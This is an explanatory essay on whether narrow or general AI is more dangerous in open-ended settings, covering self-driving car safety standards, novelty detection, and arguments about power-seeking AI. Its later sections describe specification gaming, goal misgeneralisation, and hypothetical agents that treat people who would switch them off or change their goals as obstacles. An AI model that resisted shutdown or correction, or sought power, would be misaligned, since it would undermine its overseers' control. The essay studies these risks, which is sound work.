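# Is Narrow AI Safer or More Dangerous Than General AI in Open-Ended Environments?

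## What narrow, general and open-ended mean

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, such as filtering spam or driving a car. A general system is competent across many unrelated tasks, including some that nobody trained it for. An open-ended environment is one whose possible situations nobody can list in advance, such as a public road, a home or the internet. Researchers disagree about which kind of system is more dangerous there. Safety engineers tend to worry about narrow systems, because they eventually encounter situations their builders did not plan for. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, tend to worry about general systems, because a broadly competent system with a wrong goal has many more ways to pursue it.

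A robotaxi only drives, but it weighs more than a tonne and can kill someone within a second of making a mistake. A general language model, which has no body, can use a browser, an email account and a payment card to book a flight, cancel the wrong insurance policy or send a confidential file to a stranger, and its owner may not find out until a week later. We can't say which is "safer" until we define our terms, most of which have more than one meaning.

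### Four senses of "narrow"

In a 2026 essay against the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the policy researcher Helen Toner recalls that people coined it in the early 2000s as a contrast to the AI of the day, when each model did one specific thing, like recognising zip codes or detecting credit card fraud. The meaning of "narrow" was clear for those systems because their training, competence, goal and permitted use were all narrow. A fraud detector, for example, learned from card transactions, could only score card transactions, had no objective beyond scoring them correctly, and its bank used it for nothing else.

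Training, competence, goals and use no longer have to be all narrow or all broad. Suppose a bank takes a language model trained on a large part of the internet's text and lets it answer only questions about disputed payments on a help page. The permitted use is narrow, but the model's training and competence are broad. It could write software or draft a phishing email if the help page allowed such requests. Someone else might give the same model one narrow goal, such as finding the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and let it use any website and any method. Narrow training can also go with wide use. A hospital might train a scan reader on its own patients and then sell it to clinics on another continent, where the machines and diseases are different.

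The distinction matters for safety because a limit on use lasts only as long as someone enforces it, while a limit on competence needs no enforcement. Nobody can get a chess engine to write malware, for example. So "narrow" on its own is best read as narrow in competence, and a claim that narrow AI is safe should specify whether the safety comes from limited competence or limited use.

### Breadth is not agency

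Agency means choosing actions over many steps to bring about an outcome, rather than answering a query. Autonomy means doing so without a person directing or approving the steps. People confuse both with generality, partly because the newest commercial products combine all three. Another reason is that "agent" still has no standard definition, as *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found. OpenAI's definition stresses independent work on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses the model's control over its own processes and tools. Lassiter and Bent treat agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time.

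Every combination of breadth and agency exists. A spam filter is narrow and not an agent, since it sorts a message and stops. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo is narrow but an agent, since it only plays the board game Go but picks long sequences of moves in order to win. The original ChatGPT of 2022 was general but not much of an agent. It could translate, advise and write code, but only by replying to users. A language model with a browser and a list of errands is both general and an agent. Autonomy also varies within each combination. For example, a model that runs errands but needs its owner's approval for every click has plenty of agency but very little autonomy.

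*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates four systems on separate scales from 0 to 5. Its "efficacy" scale combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are, so the same ability to cause change counts for less in a simulated game than on a street.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
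|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Waymo robotaxi | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The ratings are judgements, and both language models are now outdated, but the comparison is still useful. The robotaxi is less general than either language model, yet it has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four systems. This suggests that a system can be narrow without being limited in what it can do to people.

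Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and setting. It is therefore useful to distinguish what a system is good at from its *reach*, the set of things it can affect through its actuators, accounts, network access and influence on people. A mediocre model with an administrator's password has more reach than a much more capable one on an isolated computer. Their efficacy scale captures some of this by sorting environments into simulated, physical, and "mediated", where a human has to carry out the system's suggestions. But software that moves money or deletes files without a human in between doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

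### Putting a number on generality

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed the best-known formula. They started from an informal idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and turned it into a weighted sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent, π, is a rule that maps the history of observations, rewards and actions to the next action. The environment, μ, responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the expected total reward for π in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

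Infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, so Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description gets about one in a million. The sum of the weighted rewards is Υ, the agent's "universal intelligence".

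Legg and Hutter consider Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level. Its V is very high for chess but low in nearly every other environment, and chess has a small weight, so the sum, Υ, is tiny. They add that Garry Kasparov would remain formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. No algorithm can compute K, so researchers can approximate Υ but can't calculate it exactly for any real system.

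*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) objected to measuring intelligence by performance. Developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or hand-written knowledge, so the score is weak evidence of how the system will handle a new task. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they did not know about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The full definition adjusts for built-in knowledge ("priors"), experience, and how far the test situations differ from the practice ones. Legg and Hutter's formula makes no such adjustment, so an agent with all its answers built in scores as well as one that works them out.

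Generality is a matter of degree under both definitions. Υ is a continuous scale, with no point at which an agent turns from narrow into general. Chollet's efficiency is also a quantity, and it holds only relative to some range of tasks. On his account, even humans are general only within the range of human concerns. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rejects the notion of generality outright. Later schemes are graded too. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes it, scores depth of performance separately from breadth, so a narrow system can rank anywhere from "emerging" to "superhuman". Today's capabilities are also uneven, or "jagged" as Toner calls them, which is why some serious people can say that AGI has arrived while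 others put it a decade away.

Chollet also describes levels of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't generalise at all, since no position is new to it. An image classifier that tells new photographs of cats from new photographs of dogs generalises locally, which means it can handle new examples of a familiar kind. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of situations, including ones the system's creators could not have foreseen, and Chollet's example is a car that can drive itself anywhere. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. These levels matter for the robotaxi because driving, though a single job, involves different kinds of situation, and a system that generalises only locally won't be equipped for some of them.

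### Environments that nobody can list

An open-ended environment is one whose possible situations nobody can list in advance. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, distinguish this from complexity, since a closed system can also be very complex. Chess has more positions than anyone could write down, but its rules generate all of them. A street is open-ended because no fixed set of rules generates everything that can happen there, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a film crew staging a crash.

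Most established methods for checking software assume an environment more like chess. *Software Testing Beyond Closed Worlds* (2026) lists their assumptions as finite inputs and states, fixed objectives, and a stable idea of what counts as failure, and gives driving software as one example of a system for which these break down. Testers of such systems can look for the conditions under which bad behaviour occurs, but they can't check every case. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) explains that traditional machine learning methods also assume that the categories and the data stay the same between training and use. A model that has to work when these may change must first recognise when an input is unfamiliar.

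Openness also depends on whose knowledge we consider. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in the series of tests that Chollet began, the player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. *OPINE-World* (2026) calls this setting open "from the learner's perspective", since the designers of the puzzles know exactly what is in them. On a public road, the system's designers don't know everything it will encounter either. This makes safety harder, because they can't prepare or test the system for a situation they never thought of.

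"Open-ended AI" means something different. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for systems that keep producing outputs that are both novel and learnable to an observer. Outputs are novel if, however many the observer has seen, some later ones will be less predictable. They are learnable if studying more of the past outputs makes later ones easier to predict. Random static on a television isn't novel in this sense, because the observer soon learns all there is to know about static, and a television that keeps jumping between unrelated channels isn't learnable.

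According to Hughes and colleagues, AlphaGo meets both conditions because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could then learn from. So AlphaGo is a narrow, open-ended AI that operates in a completely closed environment. A robotaxi whose software never changes between updates is not open-ended AI, because it invents nothing, but it works in an open-ended environment. Some papers use "open-ended" in both senses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), for example, applies it to training methods that keep generating new challenges and also to the real world.

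### Names for what goes wrong

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it is used in. Some shift is certain in an open-ended environment, but its size and timing are unknown. A system is *brittle* if its performance drops sharply just outside familiar conditions, often without warning.

Engineers limit the shift by stating an *operational design domain*, the conditions (places, weather, speeds, other road users) within which a system is meant to operate. A maker might set such limits because, for example, cameras may work poorly when the sun is low and ice lengthens the stopping distance, as Hawkins explains in *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, guidance for makers of autonomous vehicles. A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear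 the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft from earlier in the year required manufacturers to describe the domain, including road type and lighting, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A stated domain narrows the permitted use, but the road inside it is still not a closed world.

*Specification gaming* means meeting an objective as written without achieving its purpose. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated robot arm that researchers wanted to stack a red block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of stacking the block, the arm earned the reward by flipping it upside down, which raised the bottom face.

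*Goal misgeneralisation* means that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent should collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) reuses the game and describes the agent as ignoring the coin completely when it is placed at random. Unlike the block-stacking reward, the reward here was correct, but training never gave the agent a reason to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires only that the system could have achieved the intended goal and that its behaviour fits a different one, so the term does not imply any inner wish.

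*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions, from capability misgeneralisation, in which it fails to act competently. Much of the disagreement between safety engineers and alignment researchers reflects this distinction. A car that fails to recognise an overturned lorry needs better perception, but giving a better model of the world to a system that already plans competently towards the wrong goal may make matters worse.

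### What "safer" measures

A system can be safer than another in at least three respects: it fails less often, its failures do less harm, or people can notice and correct them in time. These can disagree. If correction in time prevents the harm entirely, then

expected harm = failure rate × share of failures nobody corrects in time × harm per uncorrected failure.

Suppose a narrow system fails ten times in a thousand hours, people catch nine of those failures, and the remaining one does 1 unit of damage. A general system fails once in a thousand hours, people catch half of its failures, and an uncaught one does 100 units. The general system is ten times as reliable, but its expected harm is fifty times as great (50 units against 1). These figures are invented, and others could reverse the ranking, so the real ones need to be measured. An average can also hide the worst case, which matters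 a lot if it can't be undone.

The quantities also aren't independent. People may stop checking a system that rarely fails, which lowers the share of failures they catch. Correction requires a *safe fallback* as well as an attentive person. This is something a system can do when in doubt that causes little harm. Hawkins asks makers to show that a vehicle operates safely within its stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. Stopping is often a safe fallback for a car, though not on a level crossing. It's less clear what stopping safely would mean for software halfway through a series of bank transfers.

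How much harm a system can do and how easily people can correct it both depend heavily on its reach, which the deployer can change without changing the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars itself. Both versions could make the same mistake at the same rate, but a person can reject a bad recommendation before the trade is made.

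## Why narrow systems may be more dangerous in an open world

A narrow system can be excellent at its one task and still be dangerous on a public road, because it has no other abilities to use when something unplanned happens. Stopping every time would make it a nuisance, but the bigger worry is that it will carry on as normal.

### Unknown unknowns

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, distinguishes known unknowns from unknown unknowns. A known unknown is something uncertain that a system can represent, such as whether the car ahead will turn left. An unknown unknown is something the system's model of the world leaves out. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) gives two reasons why builders can't get rid of unknown unknowns by writing a complete model.

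Nobody can list every condition that must hold for an action to succeed. A car engine needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts to start, but it also won't start if there is a potato in the tailpipe. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. Nobody can list all the consequences of an action either, which is the ramification problem.

The other reason is data. Dietterich roughly summarises the theory of machine learning as

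$$\text{error rate} \propto \frac{\text{model complexity}}{\text{training data size}}$$

so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data before it was accurate. The same formula helps explain why engineers build narrow systems in the first place: a simple model of a small task can be very accurate with the data a company can actually collect.

In the conference talk *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) concludes that every AI system, including a general one, will have to act on an incomplete and partly wrong model. He compares what a system can represent with what its designers know and with everything that could happen. A narrow system's model is much more limited than a general system's because it can represent only its task. If the task is naming insects, the system has no way to represent a leaf, even though its designers know what one is.

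### From a list of hazards to a confident mistake

The failure starts when designers plan only for the hazards they know about. As Dietterich describes the usual approach, they define the task and the operational design domain, list the known hazards, put a safety margin around each, and then look for the best-performing behaviour that respects the margins. This last step causes some of the trouble, because the cheapest or fastest design tends to be right at the limit of what the margins allow. Engineers call the result "robust yet fragile" because it copes well with the listed hazards, but a small change in conditions can expose it to one that nobody listed.

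In an open world, a narrow system can encounter something that isn't on its list of known objects. Dietterich's example for self-driving cars is the Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel in the middle. Its rider stands upright like a pedestrian but moves much faster.

A human driver who came across an unfamiliar object would at least notice that it was strange, but a narrow system often can't. Dietterich's group ran into this problem with insects. Scientists judge the health of streams partly by which insects live in them, so the group trained a classifier on photographs of 54 kinds, and it did well on test photographs of those kinds. But a net dragged through a real stream also collects leaves, twigs and other species. The training method had divided the space of all possible images into 54 regions, one for each kind of insect, so the classifier had to label every image as one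 of those insects, even a photograph of a leaf.

A classifier can be made to abstain when its confidence is low, but it still makes many errors. When Dietterich's group set the threshold so that both kinds of error were equally common, the classifier rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects. In another experiment, they trained a separate novelty detector on the letters A and B and tested it on the rest of the alphabet. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the genuine As and Bs. A car that treated half of all ordinary scenes as emergencies would be useless, so designers are under pressure to set a threshold that lets some novelties through.

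Newer methods do better, though Dietterich still thought them inadequate in 2024. The better detectors scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Dietterich's explanation is that these networks detect when familiar features are missing but not when unfamiliar ones are present. An elephant with wings still has all the features the network associates with elephants, so the network classifies it as an elephant despite the wings.

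Familiar objects on the road can combine in ways that are difficult for a self-driving car to handle. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round. As Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, any decent training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar objects won't find any here.

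### A standard for situations nobody has listed

The car industry's standard for this problem is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise when everything works as its makers built it, either because the specification has a gap or because the technology isn't good enough. A condition that turns such a weakness into dangerous behaviour, such as low sun, is called a "triggering condition". An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug.

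Engineers who follow the standard sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They estimate the risk from the known hazardous scenarios and change the design until that risk is acceptable. The unknown hazardous ones are harder, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) credits the standard with originality for addressing them at all. Engineers can look for them by varying known scenarios, systematically or at random, and must then show by statistical testing that the risk from any they haven't found is low enough. In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress that one common and deadly scenario matters more than a thousand rare and harmless ones, so engineers can't judge this risk just by counting scenarios.

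According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles after release, which includes checking whether their risk estimate at release was accurate. But Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the standard optimistically assumes that engineers can find and fix enough hazards before release to make the remaining risk acceptable. Whether they can depends on how many kinds of hazard there are and how rare each one is.

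### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robotaxi completes n trips without a failure. If each trip independently fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest p that survives satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A million trips without a crash means that the crash rate is probably below three in a million. That sounds impressive, but a fleet making 500,000 trips a week could have that perfect record and still go on to crash one and a half times a week.

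Under the same rule, a company would need to drive 300 million miles without a critical mishap to show that its car has fewer than one per 100 million miles. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, recommends testing for three to ten times the target interval and arrives at a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Both figures assume that the test miles resemble the miles the car will later drive and that the car stays the same. Moving to a new city weakens the first assumption, and every software update weakens the second.

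The rule of three concerns failures. A different formula, which Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, estimates how often something *new* will turn up:

$$P(\text{next case is of an unseen type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

Here n is the number of cases so far and N₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. The formula works because a trip moved to the end of the log would be of a new type only if no other trip in the log shared its type, which is true for a fraction N₁/n of the trips.

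In a hypothetical self-driving fleet, engineers classify each trip by the strangest thing that happened on it. After a million trips, they have seen 400 types only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next trip brings a new type is therefore 400 in a million, or 0.04%. At 500,000 trips a week, that means about 200 new situations every week, at least at first. Nearly all of them may be harmless, but nobody has tested the car on any of them.

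Whether new situations eventually run out depends on how they are distributed. Koopman compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and asks what a billion miles of testing would achieve in each.

| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between encounters with any one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises before any fixes | 1 million | 1 million |
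| Share of types that appear during testing | nearly all | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix every type they saw | almost no surprises left | 1.01 million |

The engineers in both worlds would see about a thousand surprises and fix everything they saw. This would solve the problem if there were 100 types of surprise, but would improve the car by only about 1% if there were 100,000. They could work out which world they were in with the Good-Turing estimate, which uses the number of types seen only once. With 100 types, each would appear about ten times, so there would almost certainly be no types seen only once. With 100,000 types, about 990 would be seen only once, which predicts a new surprise every 1.01 million miles, the same as Koopman's figure.

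A distribution with a huge number of individually rare events has a "heavy tail". *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if dangerous road events have a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazards may be economically infeasible. The arithmetic can't show that these events have a heavy tail, and in 2018 Koopman put a question mark after the claim. In the more recent essay on edge cases, Koopman is more confident that they do, largely because companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and still haven't collected enough data to do without human help.

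The Good-Turing estimate also counts a new situation only if someone or something recognises it as new, which is an important weakness for narrow systems. If a classifier mislabels leaves as mayflies, its log will contain no leaves. Dietterich describes a similar problem with near misses. A pedestrian jumps out of a car's way, but the log records nothing wrong because the car's software confirms that it kept the required two metres of separation. The estimate is therefore likely to be too low for the systems that are worst at noticing novelty.

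### The case for breadth

Brittle systems lack *graceful extensibility*, which *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines as the ability of a system to stretch when events push it past the limits of what it normally handles. An emergency department shows some of this ability when a mass casualty event brings in far more patients than usual and the staff change their priorities, find extra resources and work differently.

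According to Woods, systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise. These systems fail less often than we might expect only because people in various roles notice trouble and fill the gaps. This can make a narrow system look more robust than it is, and the gaps remain if automation replaces those people.

The people in these stories use knowledge that has little to do with any one task. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, with what looked like enough room to drive between them. Something seemed off, so Koopman slowed down, then realised that the dog was standing on its hind legs because it was straining against a leash too thin to see. Driving on would have snagged the leash and dragged the dog. Driving manuals don't cover this situation, and handling it takes some knowledge of how dogs normally stand and why one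 might stand differently, plus the sense to slow down before working out what is wrong.

General knowledge also helps a system interpret vague instructions. Dietterich imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible. Taken literally, that could mean breaking the law and hitting pedestrians. A driver who knows why people go to airports, and that passengers would rather miss a flight than kill someone, will supply the missing conditions. General knowledge helps with improvisation too. Dietterich quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's observation that people usually know several ways to do a thing, so if one fails they can try another. In Dietterich's view, the more varied the tasks a computer learns, the more aspects of the world it will understand and the more robust its knowledge will be. According to a research summary published by the Future of Life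 Institute, a non-profit that funded some of this work, a system should consider as many variables as possible, including ones its task doesn't seem to need, because otherwise it can't detect anomalies or unexpected side effects.

In 2017, Dietterich wrote that AI systems had "a model of almost nothing". An image captioner could label a cat on a chair without representing the fact that the cat kept anyone from sitting there. By 2024 he had revised this view for foundation models, the large models trained on broad data that underlie today's chatbots. Such a model can represent nearly everything its designers know about. Given an image of the stream net's contents, it would at least have "leaf" among its possible answers.

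This is a good argument for broad knowledge, but it has limits. Dietterich cautions that what foundation models learn may be unreliable, and that each addition to a model can introduce an error that spreads through the system's reasoning. Even a model of everything people know leaves out what nobody has thought of yet. Woods, who is more sceptical still, recalls in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* pointing out the brittleness of automation since 1987 and hearing each time that the next advance would cure it. Breadth could be another promised cure that fails, and only measurement can settle whether broad models cope better with the unfamiliar. A system can also understand what the passenger wants without sharing that aim, so the argument gives us reason to expect better-informed behaviour but doesn't guarantee better goals.

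### Restricting the conditions instead

Safety engineers usually respond to brittleness by limiting where a narrow system operates, not by making the system broader. The measures in ISO 21448 include "functional restrictions" and handing authority to someone else. A shuttle that runs at walking pace along a fenced campus road, in daylight, will meet far fewer kinds of situation than a taxi in a city centre, and its engineers can more easily collect test data that resemble real use. By Dietterich's formula, a simpler environment allows a simpler model, which needs less data for the same accuracy, while a broader system needs more. Where somebody controls the site and stopping is harmless, restriction is probably the better choice.

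Restricting a system to its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, stops working when the system can't detect that it has left them. Traditionally a person was responsible for staying within the limits. A pilot, for example, is supposed to avoid flying into extreme weather. Koopman and Widen point out that a driverless car has to detect the limits itself, even when a downpour arrives on a day with a sunny forecast. The car's makers know that rain is a limit, but there are other limits they don't know about. If the training data contain too few people in yellow clothes, the car may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a construction worker, or even as a person. Koopman's team found this kind of failure in an early perception system. In effect, the system's operational design domain excluded people wearing yellow, but nobody had written that down, so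 nobody could enforce it.

Restricting a system to a fixed domain also fails when conditions inside that domain change. A system that read chest X-rays in the same hospital, with the same machines, from 2019 to 2020 would still have encountered a new disease, COVID-19. Similarly, new vehicles and new rules appear on streets where a self-driving car is already permitted to drive. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls it "inherently impossible" to define a domain that describes every situation a vehicle will face, even in simple surroundings. A narrower domain can make surprises rarer, which is often very valuable, but some will remain.

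The remaining option is to hand over to a person. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants whom a car can contact when its confidence is low. Koopman, writing after a run of recalls, regards this as an admission that the cars can't handle edge cases alone. It also adds breadth without building it into the vehicle. Engineers can add breadth at the design stage too. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) proposes using AI agents to generate rare situations that a test plan would otherwise miss. A general system could then help make a narrow one safer without controlling a car.

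But a remote assistant can only help if the car requests help. Koopman considers this a huge technical challenge because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in edge cases. This is the same problem as with the leaf and the 54 insects. The assistant then needs to understand the scene, which can take tens of seconds, and must still have enough time and control to act. Meanwhile the car may have to wait in a traffic lane, which is usually safe for its passengers but can endanger other people if it blocks a fire engine.

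Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, therefore proposes restricting deployment based on the people around a system as well as its surroundings. Researchers who studied nuclear plants and aircraft carriers found that the most reliable organisations assume they could fail in ways they haven't seen yet, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. Dietterich argues that nobody should deploy AI in a high-risk setting where the people around it can't work like this. For example, over 15 deployments of face recognition at public events, the South Wales police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms. A police force with time to check every match by hand might be able to tolerate that many false alarms, but an officer with the same software in a body camera could not when facing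 someone who may have a gun.

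## Why general systems may be more dangerous

Face recognition software that raises thousands of false alarms fails because it isn't good enough at its one job. The best-known case against general systems is about a different kind of failure, in which a system is very good at getting things done but pursues the wrong goal. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith have made versions of it, as have the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their case comes down to five premises:

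1. A broadly competent system can model people, software and its own situation.
2. Most goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.
3. Training doesn't settle what a system will pursue outside training.
4. An open environment offers many routes to those means.
5. Failures therefore tend to be large and hidden, while a narrow system's failures tend to be local and visible.

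These authors mostly have in mind future systems that outperform people at nearly everything, so some steps of the argument are weaker for today's systems. The argument also depends on all five premises being true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. MIRI's research leaders are much more confident. In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the argument, they put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

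### Modelling people, software and itself

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) identifies three properties that make a system worth worrying about. The system outperforms the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. It makes plans using a model of the world and carries them out. It also has "strategic awareness", meaning its model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

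AlphaGo makes plans, but it models only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack strategic awareness too. A robotaxi can plan a way round a parked lorry without representing the company that owns the taxi or the engineer who can recall it. Language models learn from text that is full of companies, engineers, passwords and descriptions of AI, and some of what they learn may apply to themselves. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition of the argument for existential risk that some systems will know that they are AI systems, and whether they are in training or in use.

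A model can have this knowledge without using it to pursue a goal. A model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't trying to make the business succeed, and Carlsmith doesn't count this as planning in the relevant sense. But developers can easily build a system that does pursue a goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes how a person gives a language model an objective in ordinary words, and other software then carries out the model's plan and feeds back the results so that the model can revise the plan. The model can then use whatever it knows about people and computers when planning.

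Developers could try to hide a general system's situation from it. MIRI doubts that this would work for long, because noticing contradictions is part of being intelligent. In May 2024, Anthropic altered its model Claude so that it treated the Golden Gate Bridge as part of the answer to every request. In some cases, the model noticed the contradictions in its replies and tried to work around them. One experiment doesn't prove much about future systems, but general systems are probably harder to deceive, since a system with broader knowledge has more facts to check a false story against.

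### Different goals, the same means

Bostrom (2012) defends two claims about artificial agents. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal.

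MIRI describes an agent whose only goal is to move a ball up a hill. The agent has no fear of death, but the ball will stay at the bottom if someone switches the agent off or gives it a new goal. According to MIRI, the agent would therefore treat a person who interferes as an obstacle, just as it would treat a wall. More energy, money and information would help it move the ball, and they would be just as useful for curing a disease or selling insurance.

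The chess program Stockfish, a narrow system, already shows the same pattern. It captures pieces and restricts its opponent's options because this helps it win, and nothing the opponent does will make it stop. This is harmless because Stockfish can only model and affect what is on the board. Breadth matters to this argument because it extends the same behaviour to things people care about.

These arguments assume an agent with a goal about how the world turns out, and a system can have broad abilities without such a goal. A translation model may translate 200 languages and contain a lot of information about their speakers, but it has no use for more computers once it has translated a sentence. Alex Turner, who led the best-known mathematical work on power-seeking, expressed a related doubt in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment. Turner called maximising an objective an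 unnatural way to get the properties we want from a very powerful AI agent.

MIRI replies that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. A system can't finish a large engineering project unless it returns to the target whenever something goes wrong. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that removing inconsistencies in an agent's preferences also pushes it towards consistently favouring certain outcomes. For example, an agent that would pay to swap an apple for a pear, a pear for a plum and a plum for an apple can end up with the original apple and less money. Tarsney is sceptical of the stronger claim that training would weed out every agent with this weakness.

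MIRI's reply seems better, since customers will pay for persistence whether or not the argument about apples works. But the reply shows only that general systems acquire goals about outcomes when people build them to do long tasks. Its argument therefore applies more to general agents than to general systems as such. This is why the physicist Anthony Aguirre is most concerned about systems that combine generality with autonomy and high intelligence.

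Even an agent with a goal about outcomes might not take everything that would help it achieve that goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents will therefore tend to pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. An AI system might have similar scruples. The orthogonality thesis implies only that intelligence doesn't guarantee them, so they would have to come from training.

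### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. Turner explains the idea on the blog TurnTrout with a small game. A player can take candy, which ends the game, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Each ending has a random value between 0 and 1. If the player cares only about the ending, each one has a one-in-three chance of being the best, so waiting is best for two-thirds of possible goals.

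The paper defines an agent's power in a given state as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

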